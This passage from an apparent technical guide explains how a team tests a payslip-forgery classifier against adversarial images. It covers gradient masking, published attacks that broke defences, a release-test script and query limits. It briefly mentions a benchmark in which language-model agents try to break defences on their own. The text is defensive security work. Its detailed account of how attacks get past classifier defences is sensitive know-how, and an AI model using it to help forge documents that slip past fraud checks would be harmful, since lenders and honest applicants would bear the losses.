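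| 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 64.4% | 0% |

The middle column cannot reflect real robustness. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the higher limit should never make the attacker's job harder. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other.

Some of the apparent robustness in these experiments was real, however. Another ResNet-20, trained without borderline marks, scored 100% at every limit with the usual loss. With the better loss, it still scored 100% at 8/255 and fell to 0% only at 255/255. But it classified fewer than 80% of images correctly on a test set that included borderline marks, so it would have been poor at reading ballots.

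The team cannot simply run AutoAttack to avoid this problem. One of AutoAttack's losses divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and a network with only two classes, "genuine" and "forged", has no third score. The team uses the score difference instead.

An average over both classes can also mislead. At 16/255, one of the ballot networks had a robust accuracy of 50% because the attack made it read every blank bubble as a mark but no mark as a blank. An attacker who wanted to add votes would have succeeded every time. The team therefore measures robust accuracy only on forged payslips.

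### Checking the attack

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradient masking may be affecting a test:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the changes still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger limit does not make the attack more successful.

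These signs are useful for rejecting a test, but their absence does not prove that the test is sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the list does not cover every case of gradient masking.

A stronger check tests whether the attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist. In the method from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), the tester replaces the network's last layer and trains the new one so that every test image has an adversarial example within the limit. An attack that misses many of these is too weak. When the paper applied this check to published defences, the original attack on one defence found an adversarial example only 4% of the time. For another defence, a better attack reduced robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

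### What happened when attackers adapted

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Of the defences that withstood their attacks, adversarial training had the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 47%.

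Researchers responded by testing their defences more carefully, and by 2020 nearly all new defences came with some form of adaptive attack, but many researchers still overestimated their defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 using known techniques. One defence, combined with adversarial training, had a claimed accuracy of 50.0%, but their attack reduced it to 0.16%, which was worse than adversarial training alone.

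No single attack would have worked on all 13 defences. The researchers looked for the part of each defence that was blocking the search for adversarial examples and worked around it, for example by averaging over the randomness or choosing a simpler loss. Their attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, show how far accuracy can fall after a standard test. The defence combines several noisy versions of an image with answers from different layers of a network. They attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images at the 8/255 limit and improved the attack step by step:

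| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Computed on a copy without the part that masked the gradient | 32.6% |
| Averaged over the network's randomness | 27.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

Attack code can have bugs too. In Zhang and colleagues' first report, an error in the attack allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The defence's inventor found the error, and Zhang and colleagues then corrected the attack, saved the attacked images and checked them with a separate script.

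Bugs in a defender's code can be just as misleading. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) examined Sabre, a defence accepted at a leading security conference. Its developers claimed attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time. Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. The developers revised the defence three times, and Carlini broke each revision with another small change.

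Sabre's reported results had contained clear warning signs. On one dataset, accuracy was higher under a 20-step attack (95.68%) than without an attack (83.57%). Reported accuracy was also about 93% when the attacker could change every pixel by half its range, which is enough to turn any image plain grey.

Newer work repeats the same mistakes. Some defences use an image generator to clean each picture before the network classifies it. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) traced much of this method's apparent robustness to inaccurate gradients and poor tests. In *TARO* (2026), the *DiffBreak* attack reduced two versions of the method to 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *TARO*'s own defence did better, but only in tests by its inventors. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports a similar problem in defences that protect private training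 data, where simple changes to the attacks recovered substantially more of the data.

Some defences survive a first round of adaptive attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild an image before classification. One failed, but another that produced more realistic images stayed fairly robust. Independent attackers may still break it.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 30 peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. It also tests whether language models can break defences without human help. The best agent succeeded on 21% of 51 real implementations, but the models tested are now old, so the result is weak evidence of what an attacker could automate today.

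The team therefore uses ordinary adversarial training and does not add an untested defence. The lender's website compresses every uploaded image, which might weaken some attacks. The team does not count this as protection and includes the compression in the system it attacks.

### The release test

The team writes down the test before training the final network, so that nobody can adjust the rule to fit the result:

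| Part of the test | The team's choice |
|---|---|
| Sample | 500 forged payslips, chosen at random from employers that do not appear in the training data |
| Limit | 8 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel value |
| Attacks | 100-step projected gradient descent with the usual loss, the same attack with the score difference, and one attack that uses no gradients |
| Minimum robust accuracy | 50%, after subtracting the error margin |
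| False alarms | At most 8% of a separate sample of 500 genuine payslips |
| Checks on the attack | It must find nearly all the known adversarial examples and fool the network on every payslip when there is no limit |

The team fixes the settings because robustness tests are particularly sensitive to the attack's configuration and implementation (*Geometry Is Not Robustness*, 2026). The team also records the versions of PyTorch and the attack library.

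One script attacks the new network and saves the altered payslips. A second script, which shares no attack code with the first, decides whether the network passes:

```python
import math, sys, torch
from project import load_model                  # the team's own code

FORGED, LIMIT, MINIMUM = 1, 8, 0.50
attacks = ["usual_loss.pt", "score_difference.pt", "no_gradient.pt"]

model = load_model("candidate.pt").eval()       # includes the compression
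clean = torch.load("forged_500.pt", weights_only=True)   # values 0 to 255

def flagged(images):
    with torch.no_grad():
        return model(images.float() / 255).argmax(dim=1) == FORGED

caught = flagged(clean)
for name in attacks:
    attacked = torch.load(name, weights_only=True)
    assert attacked.dtype == torch.uint8 and attacked.shape == clean.shape
    assert (attacked.int() - clean.int()).abs().max() <= LIMIT
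    caught &= flagged(attacked)

p = caught.float().mean().item()
margin = 1.96 * math.sqrt(p * (1 - p) / len(clean))
print(f"Robust accuracy {p:.1%}, margin {margin:.1%}")
sys.exit(0 if p - margin >= MINIMUM else 1)
```

A payslip counts as caught only if the network flags the original and all three attacked versions. If the network fails, the final line returns an error code, and the lender's release system does not install the network. The attack script must run again for every new network, because images that fooled an earlier version may not fool the new one.

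The error margin is needed because another 500 payslips would give a slightly different result. For robust accuracy p and n payslips, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 500, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/500) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from 45.6% to 54.4%. To pass, the network has to catch at least 272 of the 500 payslips (54.4%). A network with a true score of 50% against these attacks would pass only about 3% of the time, while one with a true score of 60% would almost always pass. Halving the margin would require 2,000 payslips.

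The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the attacks are weak, the true robust accuracy could be far below the interval's lower end. The interval also assumes that the payslips are independent, so the team includes only one from each applicant.

Trying many networks on the same sample makes a lucky pass more likely. If 20 networks each had a 3% chance of passing by luck, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 46%. The team therefore uses one sample during development and keeps a second for the final test.

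The right minimum for robust accuracy depends on what a successful attack can do. Mahmood and colleagues calculate that a ballot reader with 90% robust accuracy could still let an attacker shift the margin of a race by about 2.5 percentage points, enough to reverse a close result.

### Logs and query limits

After release, the main danger is that an applicant keeps altering a forged payslip until one version passes. The lender allows each applicant three uploads a day and does not reveal the network's scores. It logs each image with the time, account, score and network version, and alerts staff when someone uploads several nearly identical payslips. Because payslips contain personal information, the lender encrypts the log and deletes old entries.

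*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much a query limit could help. In its tests on a protected malware classifier, one black-box attack needed an average of 1,923 queries and succeeded 18.7% of the time, and another needed an average of 2,847 and succeeded 24.3% of the time. At three uploads a day, 1,923 queries would take one applicant 641 days. But an attack on an image network could need far fewer queries, and an attacker could use many accounts.

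Query limits do little to stop someone who prepares the image on a copy of the base network and uploads it once. Even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues, but a fraudster may need only one success.

Limits are especially important if a network's answers vary at random. Tramèr and colleagues found one defence that misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance, uploading the same image 20 times would give a 64% chance of at least one misclassification. *DiffBreak* found that defences based on image generators also collapse when the test allows resubmission. The team's network has no randomness, so the same image always gets the same answer.

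### Responding to an attack

The team writes the response plan before release. If the lender discovers that altered payslips are passing, it stops automatic approvals and sends new applications to staff. The engineers save the logs, search earlier approvals for similar images and identify the network version that accepted them.

If the payslips contained adversarial changes, the team adds the attack to the release test and retrains the network. The team should also try variations of the attack, because Sabre's developers repeatedly fixed one weakness and left or introduced another. If poisoned training data caused the problem, the team uses its records to remove everything from the affected source. It then retrains from the original base weights, because further training the existing network on clean data might leave part of a backdoor in place.

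Restoring the previous version is quicker than retraining, but that version may have the same weakness, so the team first runs it through the updated release test. Rehearsing the whole plan once with a simulated attack would show whether the logs contain enough information to carry it out.

### If the team cannot afford adversarial training

A team without the money or expertise for adversarial training can still use the file checks, data records, query limits and logs. It should also run the release test, even if it expects a score close to zero, because the result determines how much the lender can rely on the network.

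With a score that low, the lender should not approve a loan just because the network classifies the application as "genuine". The lender can use the network to decide which applications staff check first, but require independent confirmation for every loan above a certain amount. It should also check a random selection of smaller loans, since only these would otherwise depend on the network's classification.

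Human review helps only if the reviewers have better evidence than the image. *VeriOrigin* notes that subtle editing on a bright page is hard to see, so a second person looking at the same payslip may make the same mistake. It is much harder for an edited image to fool a reviewer who calls the employer on an independently obtained number or compares the payslip with the applicant's bank deposits.

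The lender could also ask for paper payslips and scan them itself. In the ballot experiments, printing and scanning greatly weakened most attacks. At 16/255, one small network classified none of the attacked blank bubbles correctly in digital form and all of them correctly after printing. But other networks remained vulnerable, and the attackers had not designed their images to survive printing. Requiring paper also wouldn't prevent ordinary forgery.

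The lender may be safest not judging payslips by their appearance. With the applicant's permission, it could get income figures directly from the employer or bank. Employers could also digitally sign each payslip file, which would reveal any later change. *VeriOrigin* proposes an invisible watermark for genuine images that helps locate later edits. Its score for locating edits in documents was 0.870 after slight noise but only 0.319 after light JPEG compression and 0.139 after stronger compression. The lender's website compresses every upload, so it would have to check the watermark first.
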